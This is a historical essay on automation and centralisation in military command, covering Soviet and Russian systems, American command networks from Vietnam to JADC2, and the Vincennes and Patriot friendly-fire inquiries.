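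Perimeter therefore delegated the decision to launch a retaliatory nuclear strike to a few fairly junior officers, under conditions that left them little to judge. Yarynich thought this made war less likely, because leaders who received an uncertain warning could activate Perimeter and wait, knowing that retaliation would still be possible, instead of launching at once. The argument is plausible as long as neither the sensors nor the crew make a mistake during the wait.

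The evidence that Perimeter exists is strong. The American researcher Bruce Blair described it publicly in 1993, several Soviet participants confirmed it, and the commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that it was still on duty. The evidence about the officers is weaker because it comes mainly from people's memories. Former Soviet officials interviewed for the Pentagon in the early 1990s disagreed about the automatic variant. One missile designer said that Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev had rejected it, while others described an automatic trigger as part of the working system. Yarynich's account is the most detailed, but no published technical document resolves the disagreement, and nobody outside Russia can check how the system works now.

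### The Bekaa Valley

Soviet fighter pilots trained to follow instructions from a ground controller on where to fly and often when to attack. SAGE had directed American interceptors in much the same way. Critics of the Soviet method often cite the air battles over Lebanon's Bekaa Valley in June 1982, when Israel fought a Syrian air force that had Soviet aircraft and training. On 9 June Israel destroyed most of the 19 Syrian missile batteries there. Over several days it also shot down more than 80 Syrian aircraft and, by its own account, lost none in air combat.

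The Israelis jammed the radio links between Syrian pilots and their controllers. Pilots who had learned to wait for instructions then had none, and many apparently flew on without knowing where the enemy was. This certainly hurt them, but several other things could explain much of the result:

- The Israelis had newer fighters, the F-15 and F-16, and missiles that could hit an aircraft from the front as well as from behind.
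- Their pilots were much better trained. Benjamin Lambeth of RAND concluded in 1984 that they had simply outflown and outfought the Syrians.
- Their E-2C radar aircraft could see Syrian fighters soon after take-off and direct the Israelis towards them.

The radar aircraft especially complicate the usual lesson, because Israeli pilots also got help from controllers with a wide view of the battle, but over links that worked, unlike Syria's. North Vietnamese pilots had also flown under close ground control, and they lost only about two aircraft for each American one they shot down. Israel had already shot down more than a dozen Syrian aircraft over Lebanon between 1979 and 1981 without losing any, in much smaller fights. Neither comparison is exact, because the Americans in Vietnam had less reliable missiles and Israel may have used some jamming in the earlier fights too. Together they suggest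 that dependence on ground control made Syria's defeat worse, but that Syria would probably have lost heavily anyway.

### Akatsiya-M and the war in Ukraine

Russia returned to the idea of an integrated system when it began reforming its armed forces in 2008. The Jamestown Foundation's *The Revolution in Russian Military Decision-Making* describes the aim as acting faster than a future enemy. The main system for army headquarters is Akatsiya-M. According to the Eurasia Daily Monitor's *Russian Military Introduces New Automated Command-and-Control Systems* (2019), the 1st Guards Tank Army was the first to test a new version, and the 6th Combined-Arms Army in St Petersburg was due to receive it next. Akatsiya-M was meant to connect the defence ministry's command centre in Moscow with commanders in the field, and to join the separate systems that the navy, air force and paratroopers had each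 acquired. The reported cost was 21 billion roubles, then about $330 million.

Russian specialists said it made the command cycle two to three times shorter. Leningrad's planners had reported a similar saving on their calculations half a century earlier, though the 2019 claim covers the whole cycle. The army tried a further program in its Tsentr 2019 exercise. It gave commanders a ranked list of options within seconds, and they could tell it to prioritise speed, expected losses or supply use. The Eurasia Daily Monitor's *Moscow Showcases Breakthrough in Automated Command and Control* (2019) concluded that Russian command was now faster than NATO's. Both articles rest largely on Russian officials and media, and an exercise that the defence ministry designs and reports on is a weak test.

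The full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 was a much harder test. Both armies named in 2019 fought in the north-east, and neither achieved its early aims. Many Russian units talked over unencrypted radios and mobile phones. Senior officers went forward to sort out problems in person, and Ukraine killed several of them. Russia had no single commander for the whole operation until April 2022.

There is too little public evidence of where the army used Akatsiya-M, or whether it was working, to conclude that the system failed. Poor planning and too few troops would have undermined the operation even with good software. The leadership also kept the plan secret, so many officers learned that they were going to war only shortly before it began, and a system connecting every headquarters could not have prepared them for it.

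Russian forces did become faster at some tasks. Researchers at RUSI reported in 2022 that Russian artillery could fire within three to five minutes of a drone finding a target, compared with about half an hour without a drone. But this improvement came from connecting drones to guns, several echelons below an army headquarters. By 2024 many units were sharing drone video through Discord, a commercial American chat service. When the Russian government blocked Discord that October, pro-war bloggers complained that the ban was disrupting command at the front. Akatsiya-M may have helped generals, but it had evidently not given these units a tool they preferred to Discord.

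## American command networks from Vietnam to joint all-domain command

Since the 1960s, American generals and presidents have often had communications good enough to watch and direct small units thousands of miles away. The evidence of how they used them comes mostly from single crises and officers' complaints. It shows fairly well how senior leaders intervened, but rarely whether a local commander would have done better.

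### Commanders overhead in Vietnam

Senior officers in Vietnam could use a helicopter and a radio to follow a fight that an earlier generation would have learned about from reports. According to StrategyPage's *Leadership* (2016), a battalion commander in contact with the enemy might have the brigade, division and corps commanders all circling overhead, giving advice or orders. Signallers could also patch a telephone call from the White House through to the battalion. StrategyPage gives no figures for how often this happened, so it is better evidence that officers resented the practice than that it was routine.

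Garicano's theory of hierarchies accounts for the time managers spend answering questions. In Vietnam, superiors often asked the questions, which used up their subordinates' time. If three commanders in helicopters overhead each talk to the battalion commander for two minutes in every ten, he has four minutes left for his companies under fire. The historian Martin van Creveld, who covers Vietnam in *Command in War*, concluded that helicopters, like the telegraph and radio before them, brought commanders new limitations as well as new possibilities.

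General William Westmoreland, who led American forces in Vietnam until 1968, wanted more automation. In a 1969 speech he predicted an automated battlefield on which commanders would be "continually aware of the entire battlefield panorama", as Reynolds recounts in *Seeing, Knowing, and Deciding* (2022). The Air Force was already trying something similar on the Ho Chi Minh Trail, North Vietnam's supply route through Laos. Aircraft dropped sensors that picked up sound and vibration, and computers in Thailand used the signals to estimate where trucks were going so that bombers could attack them. Despite all this data, the headquarters had little means of checking what its bombs had hit. The historian Paul Edwards notes that the Air Force eventually claimed to have destroyed more trucks than American officials thought North Vietnam had.

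### The *Mayaguez*

The Pentagon set up the Worldwide Military Command and Control System (WWMCCS) in the early 1960s to connect its command posts, computers and communications. Its hub was the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon. In May 1975 the centre helped to run a rescue on the other side of the world, and the surviving logs record the orders almost minute by minute.

On 12 May 1975, Cambodian forces seized an American merchant ship, the *Mayaguez*. President Gerald Ford and the National Security Council decided how to respond. The Joint Chiefs of Staff passed the decisions to Admiral Noel Gayler's Pacific headquarters in Hawaii, which directed the forces at the scene through an Air Force headquarters in Thailand. A telephone conference linked the headquarters. According to CINCPAC's *The SS Mayaguez Incident* (1976), the official history by Gayler's headquarters, this allowed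 decision-makers in Washington to control events directly. It also caused confusion about who was in charge. The headquarters in Thailand first told its units that it would be acting on direction from the Pentagon, but about three hours later Hawaii sent a message putting itself back in the chain of command.

The Joint Chiefs asked for a plan just before 1 a.m. on 14 May, Washington time, and received it more than 12 hours later, at 1.30 p.m., according to the *After Action Report US Military Operations SS Mayaguez and Kaoh Tang Island*. Under the plan, Marines would board the ship and land on Koh Tang, the island where the planners thought the crew might be, while aircraft from the carrier *Coral Sea* bombed the mainland. The order log in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *SS Mayaguez/Koh Tang After Action Report* (1975) covers what happened next. Cambodian time was 11 hours ahead of the times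 in the table.

| Washington time, 14 May | Order |
|---|---|
| 16:45 | The National Security Council orders the boarding and the landing. The Joint Chiefs relay this to Hawaii by 16:52. |
| 17:10 | The council adds strikes on the mainland, the first to arrive at 20:45. |
| 20:29 | The Joint Chiefs tell Hawaii not to release the aircraft for strikes on the harbour. |
| 20:34 | They tell Hawaii to use every available means of communication to divert the aircraft. |
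| 20:44 | They order all the carrier's strikes to stop, by voice and in writing. |
| 20:48 | They correct themselves by voice: the first wave is to strike. |
| 20:52 | The Pentagon passes on word from Brent Scowcroft, Ford's deputy national security adviser, that everything is to go ahead as planned. |
| 20:58 | Hawaii tells Thailand to proceed. |
| 21:18 | A written order cancels the written order of 20:44. |

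The reversals followed a Cambodian radio broadcast that announced the release of the ship but did not mention the crew, so Ford let the strikes go ahead. The links carried each change to Hawaii within minutes, including a cancellation one minute before the first bombs were due. But for half an hour the latest written order contradicted the latest spoken one, and an officer who followed the written order would have kept the aircraft from attacking. With slower communications, the pilots would probably have received only the original order.

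Senior headquarters also gave instructions about small matters. At 19:47 the headquarters in Hawaii directed two helicopters, by call sign, to land on the island. At 21:06 it told the headquarters in Thailand to warn the Marine commander not to attack before reinforcements arrived. An hour later the White House asked for an estimate of when more Marines would land. CINCPAC later complained that superiors had sent improvised questions and that conflicting reports had reached Washington through each service's separate channels.

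Shortly after midnight, Washington decided to pull the Marines out. At 00:46 the headquarters in Hawaii noted that the Marine commander could not join up his scattered force and needed 100 more men because he could not secure a landing zone. Six minutes later it asked the headquarters in Thailand to make sure he understood that his superiors wanted to extract him "now", although he knew better than they did what that would take. That evening in Cambodia, the Hawaii headquarters asked him whether to continue the evacuation in the dark and accepted his recommendation to do so. After hours of continuous monitoring, it was still only "relatively certain" that everyone was off the island. Three Marines remained there, and the Cambodians later killed them.

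The crew were not on Koh Tang while the Marines were there, because a fishing boat had taken them to the mainland on the morning before the landing. American pilots had orders to stop boats leaving the island, but they saw what looked like Westerners on deck and did not sink this one. They reported this, and Ford himself decided to let the boat go. This was probably the most important decision of the crisis, and it went well because the pilots first used their discretion and then could quickly reach someone able to change the policy.

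The levels of command between the president and the pilots also affected the outcome. In an account published by the Department of Defense, the researcher Christopher Lamb says that the Pentagon refused to issue an order to fire on all patrol boats and cut back air strikes that Ford had ordered. Lamb thinks, in hindsight, that this saved the crew and reduced the Marines' casualties. A president with a direct line to every pilot could have bypassed the Pentagon. But the same reluctance could have been disastrous had the boats been carrying reinforcements to Koh Tang, so the episode does not justify disobedience in general. Congress later strengthened the middle of the chain of command through the Goldwater–Nichols Act of 1986, which gave regional commanders fuller command over forces from all the services. Lamb traces the act partly to this crisis.

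Most of the control over the *Mayaguez* operation went through voice circuits, and WWMCCS computers do not appear in the order log. Communications therefore centralised decisions in this case without much automation. Many conversations went unrecorded, however, so the officers at the scene may have had more say than the log suggests.

### Strategic Computing

In 1983 DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, began a programme to automate some of the judgement that the Worldwide Military Command and Control System (WWMCCS) had left to people. The programme's plan, *Strategic Computing* (1983), describes WWMCCS as supplying data without helping people generate options or weigh uncertain outcomes.

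The plan uses an example from a recent war to show what was wrong with existing computers. Four aircraft approached a radar in a group, then split in four directions as they came over the horizon. The radar's computer tracked the centre of the group and lost all four. The remedy was logically simple, but the troops in the field had no way to program it. Specialists at home had to write and test new software and fly it out, which took several days. SAGE's sector commanders had depended on distant programmers in much the same way.

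DARPA hoped to solve such problems with expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists. One of its three main projects was a battle-management system for a group of ships around an aircraft carrier. The system would work through a battle roughly as a staff does:

1. It would display the forces on both sides and rank guesses about what the enemy intended, with reasons.
2. It would propose courses of action, simulate each one, and explain how attractive the likely results were.
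3. The commander would choose.
4. The system would write the operation plan, send it out, and compare events with the simulation to see whether the plan needed changing.

In this human-machine team, the machine listed the options and the person chose among them. DARPA estimated that the expert systems would need some 20,000 rules, compared with an average of about 2,000 in existing ones. They would also need a computer that could carry out ten billion instructions a second, at least 250 times as many as the most powerful conventional machines of the day.

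DARPA expected the whole programme, which also included a self-driving vehicle and an electronic assistant for pilots, to cost about $600 million in its first five years. *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002), a history that DARPA originally commissioned, puts the amount spent by 1993 at about $1 billion. The money came more slowly than planned. For 1986 the administration asked Congress for $142 million, but budget cuts and a diversion to a university computing centre left only $104 million.

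The naval project split into two, one of them for the Pacific Fleet's headquarters at Pearl Harbor, where engineers set up a test room near the operations centre. According to the Good Science Project, they fed the room the same live data that the headquarters received, but isolated it so that mistakes could not affect real ships. Naval officers tried each version and told the developers what to change. The first expert system, which tracked ships' readiness and helped assign them to tasks, arrived in June 1986. By 1987 the Navy was using it routinely, and it did in 90 minutes what had taken the staff 15 hours. This tenfold saving is larger than the 3.1-fold one that Soviet officers reported from Leningrad, though the two systems did different work. Four more expert systems were supposed to follow at Pearl Harbor, but work on the second started almost a year late and on the other three later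 still.

The other project put a system on the carrier *Carl Vinson*. The Navy found it useful enough in exercises to send an improved version on a six-month tour, even though it could not keep up with events. Many of its developers at Carnegie Mellon University had no security clearance, so they built its knowledge base with invented data and handed it to a Navy laboratory, which added the secret information and removed it before returning the software.

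Roland and Shiman judge that battle management succeeded while the wider programme failed. DARPA had wanted general-purpose machine intelligence that it could apply to many military problems. Salisbury's *A Cautionary Tale on Ambitious Feats of AI* (2020) explains that each system worked only in the setting it was built for, and that faster computers did not change this. This was a limit of 1980s software. Today's language models transfer knowledge between subjects fairly easily, so the failure is poor evidence about what AI can do for a staff now.

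The software's success at Pearl Harbor is little evidence for or against centralisation, because fleet headquarters already assigned the fleet's ships. The software made those decisions easier.

### Future Combat Systems

The U.S. Army's Future Combat Systems, which began around 2000, depended much more on its network. The Army wanted to replace tanks and other heavy vehicles with lighter ones, drones and ground robots, all connected by radio. A light vehicle cannot survive many hits, so its crew would have to find the enemy before being found, hence the slogan "see first, understand first, act first".

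Seeing the enemy first required automated data fusion, in which software combines reports from many sensors into one picture. If a drone and a scout each report a tank, and the two positions are 200 metres apart, the software must determine whether there are one or two tanks. A crew may drive into a tank missing from its screen because the software merged two into one, or waste a missile because it showed one tank as two. The Navy's first computers had a similar problem with aircraft reported by two ships, but a ground battle also has hills, buildings, decoys and far more vehicles.

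The Pentagon cancelled the programme in 2009, after the Army had spent roughly $18 billion. RAND researchers published a study of the failure in 2012. Reynolds reports that they blamed over-ambitious timetables and changing goals, among other things. They also found that the command system performed poorly at fusing data into a common picture, which weakened what they called "a key operational linchpin". Command and control was only a limited part of their study, so it does not show how much of the failure came from the network and how much from the vehicles. But making the vehicles depend on the network was a design choice, because an army that adds a network to its existing tanks can still use them if the network performs poorly.

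### Drone video and tactical generals

An air operations centre is the headquarters that plans and directs an air campaign across a theatre. In the 1991 Gulf War, its daily order ran to 5,000 pages and took 72 hours to prepare. In *The Command or Control Dilemma*, a paper for the Air War College, Roman (1997) argued that military hierarchies tend to use new information technology to tighten central control, just when faster wars call for less of it. He warned that if commanders gather information faster but don't make decisions faster, they will be well informed but act too late.

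By 2003 the centres could act much faster. On 7 April, a bomber hit a building in Baghdad about 45 minutes after a report that Saddam Hussein was inside, and about 12 minutes after the crew received the coordinates. The added speed did not make the original report more reliable. Saddam survived, and the bombs killed civilians.

Drones then gave senior officers live video of individual people. On the first night of the war in Afghanistan, in October 2001, a CIA drone followed a convoy thought to be carrying the Taliban's leader, Mullah Omar. General Tommy Franks, watching from his headquarters in Florida, did not allow a strike on the building the men entered, because of who else might be inside. The drone's crew fired at a vehicle outside instead, and Omar escaped. As in the *Mayaguez* operation, sharing the picture did not make clear who was in command. Generals at the air operations centre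 in Saudi Arabia, who were supposed to be running the air war, saw the explosion on the same video and did not know who had ordered it.

Officers came to call superiors who did this "tactical generals". P. W. Singer, then at the Brookings Institution, popularised the term with the story of a four-star general who spent two hours watching a compound on video, ordered the strike, and chose the size of the bomb. Simonetti and Tripodi (2020), in *Automation and the Future of Command and Control*, fear that such commanders will move their subordinates like chess pieces instead of coaching them. Intermediate headquarters may also lose their purpose if senior leaders can deal directly with the people operating the weapons.

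Senior commanders have long wanted their own view of the battle. Lieutenant Colonel Gary Griffin's *The Directed Telescope* describes how they used trusted officers to look past the normal chain of reports. These officers could talk to the local commander and come back with an explanation. With a drone's camera, a general sees a small area in great detail but has to supply the explanation, which makes it easy to feel better informed than the people on the ground.

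The evidence for the complaint is mainly stories like Singer's and arguments about what the technology makes tempting. Nobody has published a count of how often generals took over strikes, or compared the results with those of strikes that junior officers controlled. Singer's general may well have been more careful than a tired captain. The clearer drawback is that nobody else could do the general's own job during those two hours.

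### When close control makes sense

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, commanders needed permission from Donald Rumsfeld, the Secretary of Defense, for any strike they expected to kill more than 30 civilians. The air commander said afterwards that they had asked more than 50 times and that Rumsfeld had agreed every time. The review may still have done more than add delay. Commanders who knew they would have to justify a strike to Rumsfeld may have dropped the worst proposals or redesigned them with smaller bombs, and the approval rate would not reflect that.

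Approval took far longer for strikes outside recognised war zones. A leaked Pentagon study, which *The Intercept* published in 2015, covered operations in Yemen and Somalia in 2011 and 2012. On average, the president took 58 days to approve a target, and forces then had 60 days to carry out the strike. A faster network would not have shortened the approval much, because officials spent that time gathering intelligence and debating whether the person was worth killing.

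There is a good case for such control when strikes are few and a mistake could bring down a friendly government or start a war. A drone crew cannot know that a diplomat is about to sign an agreement with the country below, and it will not have to answer for the consequences. As with the Navy's choice between approval and veto, whether to require approval depends on how much worse a bad strike is than a missed opportunity. If approval only delays good strikes, even a modest difference justifies it. The harm from mistakenly bombing a wedding in a neutral country could easily be great enough to justify requiring approval, but the harm from bombing the wrong trench in a full-scale war usually would not be, especially since a commander there may need hundreds of decisions a day.

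This argument supports having a president or general decide whether to strike and set limits on the harm, but it gives much less support to having them choose the bomb. A leader can also exercise this control by setting rules in advance, as Goldfarb and Lindsay expect when one judgement fits many cases. But 20 years of counter-terrorism accustomed American officers to communications links that nobody jammed and targets that often stayed put for hours, and the habits they formed suit operations in Yemen better than a war with China.

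### Joint all-domain command and control

The Pentagon's current project, joint all-domain command and control (JADC2), aims to connect sensors, commanders and weapons across all the services, so that, for example, an Army missile battery could fire at a ship found by an Air Force aircraft. Its public strategy, from early 2022, has three parts: "sense", "make sense" and "act". Reynolds points out that this closely follows Westmoreland's forecast and the slogan of Future Combat Systems. The resemblance justifies some suspicion of the claims about JADC2, although the technology has changed far more than the slogans. In February 2024 the Pentagon announced that a first version was working, and the Maven targeting software has become one of its main tools.

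Early work on JADC2 concentrated on shared data, cloud computing and making the services' equipment compatible. An article published by the Hudson Institute in 2020 argued that the Pentagon should first work out who should decide what. Otherwise, the new connections would carry information up to the existing headquarters and orders back down, creating a more rigid hierarchy that depends on communications Russia or China would attack first. The article recalled network-centric warfare, the 1990s plan to win through superior connections, which the armed forces scaled back after finding that they had neither the money nor the technology for it.

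Garicano's model leads to the same prediction, because better communication links move decisions up the chain of command unless junior commanders also get better tools for finding answers themselves. An armed force that buys the links ten years before the tools will become more centralised in the meantime, and its officers may not want to return to decentralised command.

The Hudson Institute instead proposes giving many commanders planning and prediction software and letting them coordinate whenever communications links work. That would bring American forces closer to an edge organisation, whose lower-level members share information and have the right to make decisions. A commander who was cut off and free to improvise could then also plan a complex operation, as in the AI-equipped forward post that Kaushal imagined.

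As evidence, the article compares China's centralised response to Covid-19 with the more local American one. The comparison is weak because the pandemic had barely begun and the two countries differ in far more than how they make decisions. The warning about JADC2 is also a prediction rather than a finding. The *Mayaguez* log and the drone stories make it credible, because leaders in both cases used new links to bypass their subordinates before anyone had agreed on when they should. The Navy is a partial counterexample, since its admirals kept to command by negation even after NTDS gave them a shared picture of the fleet's contacts.

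## Accident investigations

When a warship or a missile battery shoots down the wrong aircraft, investigators can often recover second-by-second computer recordings as well as crew statements, and so compare what the machine displayed with what the crew believed it displayed. Inquiries into two American air-defence systems found nearly opposite failures. The crew of a Navy cruiser in 1988 acted on one another's mistaken reports even though their computer had better data, while the Army's Patriot crews in 2003 trusted a computer that was wrong.

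### The *Vincennes*, minute by minute

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus flying from Bandar Abbas, Iran, to Dubai, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship's Aegis system combined a long-range radar with computers, displays and missiles. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the inquiry for Central Command, the headquarters for American forces in the region. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), which consists of his report and his superiors' comments on it, compares the ship's data tapes with the crew's memories.

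The *Vincennes* and a frigate were already fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off, 27 minutes late, from an airfield that fighters also used. Iran had recently moved F-14s there, and intelligence reports had warned of an attack over the 4 July weekend. A year earlier an Iraqi aircraft had mistakenly hit another American ship, the *Stark*, and killed 37 sailors. Distances in the table are in nautical miles.

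| Time (GMT) | What Aegis recorded | What the crew did |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 47 miles away at 900 feet, sending a civilian transponder code | An operator labels the aircraft "unknown assumed enemy", as orders require for every aircraft from Iran. |
| 06:49 | 40 miles, 4,000 feet | The ship sends its first warning, on a military frequency. |
| 06:50 | 34 miles, 6,160 feet | The identification supervisor reports a code that Iranian F-14s use. Warnings begin on the civilian distress frequency. |
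| 06:51 | 29 miles, 7,000 feet | The ship tells the task force commander that it will fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turns away. An officer calls out that it may be an airliner. |
| 06:52 | 20 miles, about 10,000 feet | Captain Will Rogers decides to wait. |
| 06:53 | 16 miles, 11,230 feet | Late in this minute, a petty officer starts reporting that the aircraft is descending. |
| 06:54:05 | 12 miles, about 12,400 feet | Rogers turns the firing key. |
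| 06:54:43 | 8 miles, 13,500 feet | The first missile hits. |

Rogers fired about four minutes after learning of the aircraft, and he had spent much of that time dealing with the gunboats. One of the ship's two guns jammed at 06:50. To keep the other pointed at the boats, the ship turned so hard at 30 knots that books and equipment fell off the desks in the control room.

### Good data, wrong reports

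The tapes show an airliner climbing steadily inside its air corridor. The crew made two mistakes about it, and the equipment contributed to both.

The F-14 code was probably a genuine signal from another aircraft. When an operator selected an aircraft to question its transponder, the equipment kept listening at the aircraft's original distance until the operator moved the listening window by hand. The identification supervisor left the window near the airfield for almost 90 seconds. A military aircraft on the ground there could have answered, and atmospheric conditions that day carried radio signals unusually far.

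The reported descent is harder to explain, because the aircraft never descended before the missile hit it. Four large screens showed each aircraft's position, course and speed, but its altitude appeared only as a number on a small read-out at each console, so someone had to remember the previous number to see that an aircraft was climbing. A Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist suggested "scenario fulfilment", meaning that the petty officer was sure an F-14 was attacking and unconsciously made the data fit. Fogarty also thought the petty officer might have confused the falling range with the altitude. Some of the crew remembered 7,800 feet, which was the airliner's altitude as it fell, about half a minute after the hit.

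A change of track number may have added to the confusion. The *Vincennes* first tracked the airliner as 4474, then switched to 4131 to match another ship's report. A British ship soon used 4474 for an aircraft more than 100 miles away that was flying at 448 knots, and someone on the *Vincennes* called up that track for five seconds. Two of the crew later remembered the airliner flying at 445 to 450 knots, when its speed was about 380. Fogarty's team found that the data link had not put two aircraft under the airliner's new number, but someone could still have looked up the old one.

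Rogers's air-warfare adviser sat beside him and could have checked the altitude at a glance. The adviser later said that data "doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people" he knew to be reliable. Trusting people over data in this way is the reverse of automation bias. Fogarty concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the computer's information.

The reviewers disagreed about how much the false reports of a descent mattered. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought they probably did not determine the decision to fire, because the aircraft was still approaching from a military airfield during a battle and ignoring warnings. General George Crist, who led Central Command, thought they might have been pivotal. Rogers had held his fire at 20 miles and fired within about 30 seconds of the first report of a descent, which supports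 Crist's view. But the aircraft was also nearing ten miles, the range inside which the ship's missiles became less reliable, and he may have fired then for that reason.

Investigators could not have found any of this out without the tapes. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reports that Crowe, in his first public account, described an aircraft diving at more than 500 miles an hour outside its corridor. An inquiry based only on the crew's testimony might well have confirmed that account. But the tapes held no record of what Rogers and his adviser did at their own consoles, and Fogarty had neither the wreckage nor the flight recorder.

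### Who could have stopped the shot

On board, only Rogers and his tactical action officer could authorise a launch. Rogers used command by negation, so he depended heavily on his subordinates' reports. He had also moved his most experienced air-warfare officer from the usual console to the seat beside him and assigned that officer to report to the task force by radio. The less experienced officer left at the console pressed the launch buttons in the wrong order, while a colleague requested a guidance radar from the system more than 20 times. Crist thought the new arrangement had removed a second check on the air picture.

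Giving the decision to a higher echelon would probably have changed nothing, because Rogers asked his task force commander for permission and got it, on the sole condition that he warn the aircraft first. The commander, on a flagship in Bahrain, could not check Rogers's account. The flagship's data link was not working, and its airline timetables were in a different office from the one where he was following the battle.

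Another ship, the frigate *Sides*, was about 18 miles away and tracked the same aircraft with simpler equipment. Some of its crew thought the aircraft was an airliner, and its captain judged that it was no threat to his ship. The two ships exchanged tracks automatically, but the inquiry does not record anyone on the *Sides* telling Rogers about these doubts. The crew of the *Sides* may have judged better because the aircraft was not flying towards them and they were not fighting gunboats, so the comparison does not show that less automation would have helped.

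The effect of more automation would have depended on which job the computer took over. The ship's automatic rule for labelling aircraft as enemies applied only above 1,150 knots, three times the airliner's speed. But a computer carrying out the plan that the *Vincennes* announced at 06:51 would have fired at 20 miles, more than a minute before Rogers did. The computer's accurate altitude data would not have prevented this, because the plan did not mention altitude. The airliner's pilots were probably too busy with take-off and air-traffic control to listen to the distress frequency, so they would have missed a computer's warnings as well.

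Automating more of the analysis while leaving the decision to Rogers would have been much more useful. Fogarty recommended an option to show altitude on the large screens and a listening window that followed the selected aircraft. Crowe wanted the screens to show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending.

### Research on decisions under stress

Fogarty also recommended that the Navy study the effects of stress on the crews of such complex ships. In 1990 it began Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS), a research programme that ran for most of the decade. Interviews with officers about real encounters suggested that they spent most of their effort working out what an aircraft was and seldom compared several responses. Software that generates more options would not help them much in identifying aircraft.

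Researchers in San Diego built a display that plotted each aircraft's recent height and speed and listed the evidence for and against each explanation of its behaviour. In simulated encounters, experienced officers using the display understood the situation better and spent less time asking one another for basic facts.

Other researchers, Elliot Entin and Daniel Serfaty, trained teams of naval officers to notice signs of stress in one another and to pass on information before anyone asked for it. In some teams the leader also gave regular short summaries of the situation, which gave the others a chance to object. The trained teams did better in a simulated control room than untrained ones. The pressure in these experiments came from heavy workloads and ambiguous aircraft, and the researchers could not make anyone believe that a missile was about to hit them. So although the results are good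 evidence that displays and communication habits matter, they can't show that either would have saved Flight 655.

### Patriot's friendly fire in 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a U.S. Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. An American F-16 pilot also fired on a Patriot battery after mistaking it for an Iraqi one. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Secretary of Defense, examined Patriot's performance. Its task force included Robert Everett, who had helped build SAGE half a century earlier.

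The board judged Patriot's defence against missiles a substantial success. Crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none did any damage. Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft in about 41,000 coalition sorties, or roughly one in 20,000. But those two aircraft made up 18 per cent of the 11 engagements by American batteries. When almost everything in the sky is friendly, even a very low error rate can mean that a large share of engagements are mistakes. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles and Patriot had made the same two mistakes, they would have been about 0.2 per cent of its engagements. The board therefore thought Patriot's largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack but was a poor fit for this war.

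The Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March when a Patriot computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710*, the classification rules covered such missiles from all over the world and were so broad that a Tornado descending to land could match them. The British inquiry thought the rules should have covered only the missiles Iraq was known to have. FlightGlobal (2004) reported that the Tornado's identification equipment had also failed, probably because it lost power, though it seemed to the crew to be working.

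FlightGlobal reports that the battery was operating autonomously because of a communications problem. Its own communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it could reach its battalion only through a neighbouring battery and did not have the wider air picture. The rules of engagement allowed it to fire in self-defence. John Hawley, a psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, says the crew had less than ten seconds to decide, while the British inquiry put the time at about a minute. The inquiry also believed that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

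Caplin (2004), the British minister who presented the findings to Parliament, said no single cause was to blame. The weapon misclassified the aircraft and the crew accepted the classification, but the Army had also put an isolated crew in charge of a weapon whose rules made this mistake likely.

### "Bring your launchers to ready"

After losing the Tornado, commanders wanted to check each target again before firing. They left the batteries' computers in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so no launcher could fire until someone made it ready. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes how this safeguard failed on 2 April. Radar interference made a false ballistic missile appear on the screens. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only to prepare. But the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first launcher to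 become ready fired, and its missile destroyed the F/A-18.

The battery could not fire until a person at a higher echelon acted, but this gave people less control than it appears to, because battalion controlled the launchers' readiness while the battery's computer controlled the firing. The tactical director either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode. An Army inquiry recommended a reprimand because the director had not destroyed the missile in flight. Hawley thought this was unfair hindsight.

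Less automation would almost certainly have prevented the second accident, because making the launchers ready in semiautomatic mode would not have fired anything. It would have done less to protect the Tornado, because the operators fired at it after accepting what their screen showed. They needed more time or a reason to doubt the computer. Turning off automatic mode everywhere might also have let some of the nine ballistic missiles through.

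Automatically comparing tracks from several radars would probably have helped in both cases. A second radar would probably not have shown the false missile, and the wider network might have shown that the Tornado was a friendly aircraft on its way home. The Defense Science Board found that the links and the software for matching tracks were not good enough, and that a battery could be "very much alone". It also found that the main electronic system for identifying friendly aircraft had performed very poorly, as it had in many earlier exercises.

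Requiring battalion's permission might have saved the Tornado, but only if a battery that could not get an answer had to hold its fire. A real anti-radiation missile could then have destroyed the battery while it waited. Battalion was already involved in the F/A-18 case, and its order set off the launch. Crews may also break such a rule under pressure. An Iranian battery shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 in January 2020, and Iranian investigators said that its operator had needed permission, could not reach the command centre, and fired anyway. *Meaning-less Human Control* discusses this case alongside both American ones.

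### Supervisors without a supervisor's training

Hawley had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s. He argues that automation had changed the crew's job from operating a weapon to supervising one, as Bainbridge had described in industry, but that the Army had not changed the training to match. Patriot's engineers adapted its automatic mode from Safeguard, a system for defending against nuclear missiles, where a mistaken shot was a minor concern. The automatic mode gave crews few opportunities to influence an engagement once it had begun.

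*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a review of the Army's work on Patriot's human factors, traces the accidents to several earlier decisions. Tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft, but crew training did not cover this. Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi missiles in 1991 then encouraged a culture of reacting quickly and trusting the system without question. Units practised set drills and often gave important positions to inexperienced soldiers. An Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) partly supports this account. It says that after 12 years of training mainly against ballistic missiles, officers had lost some of the skills they needed to keep track of aircraft.

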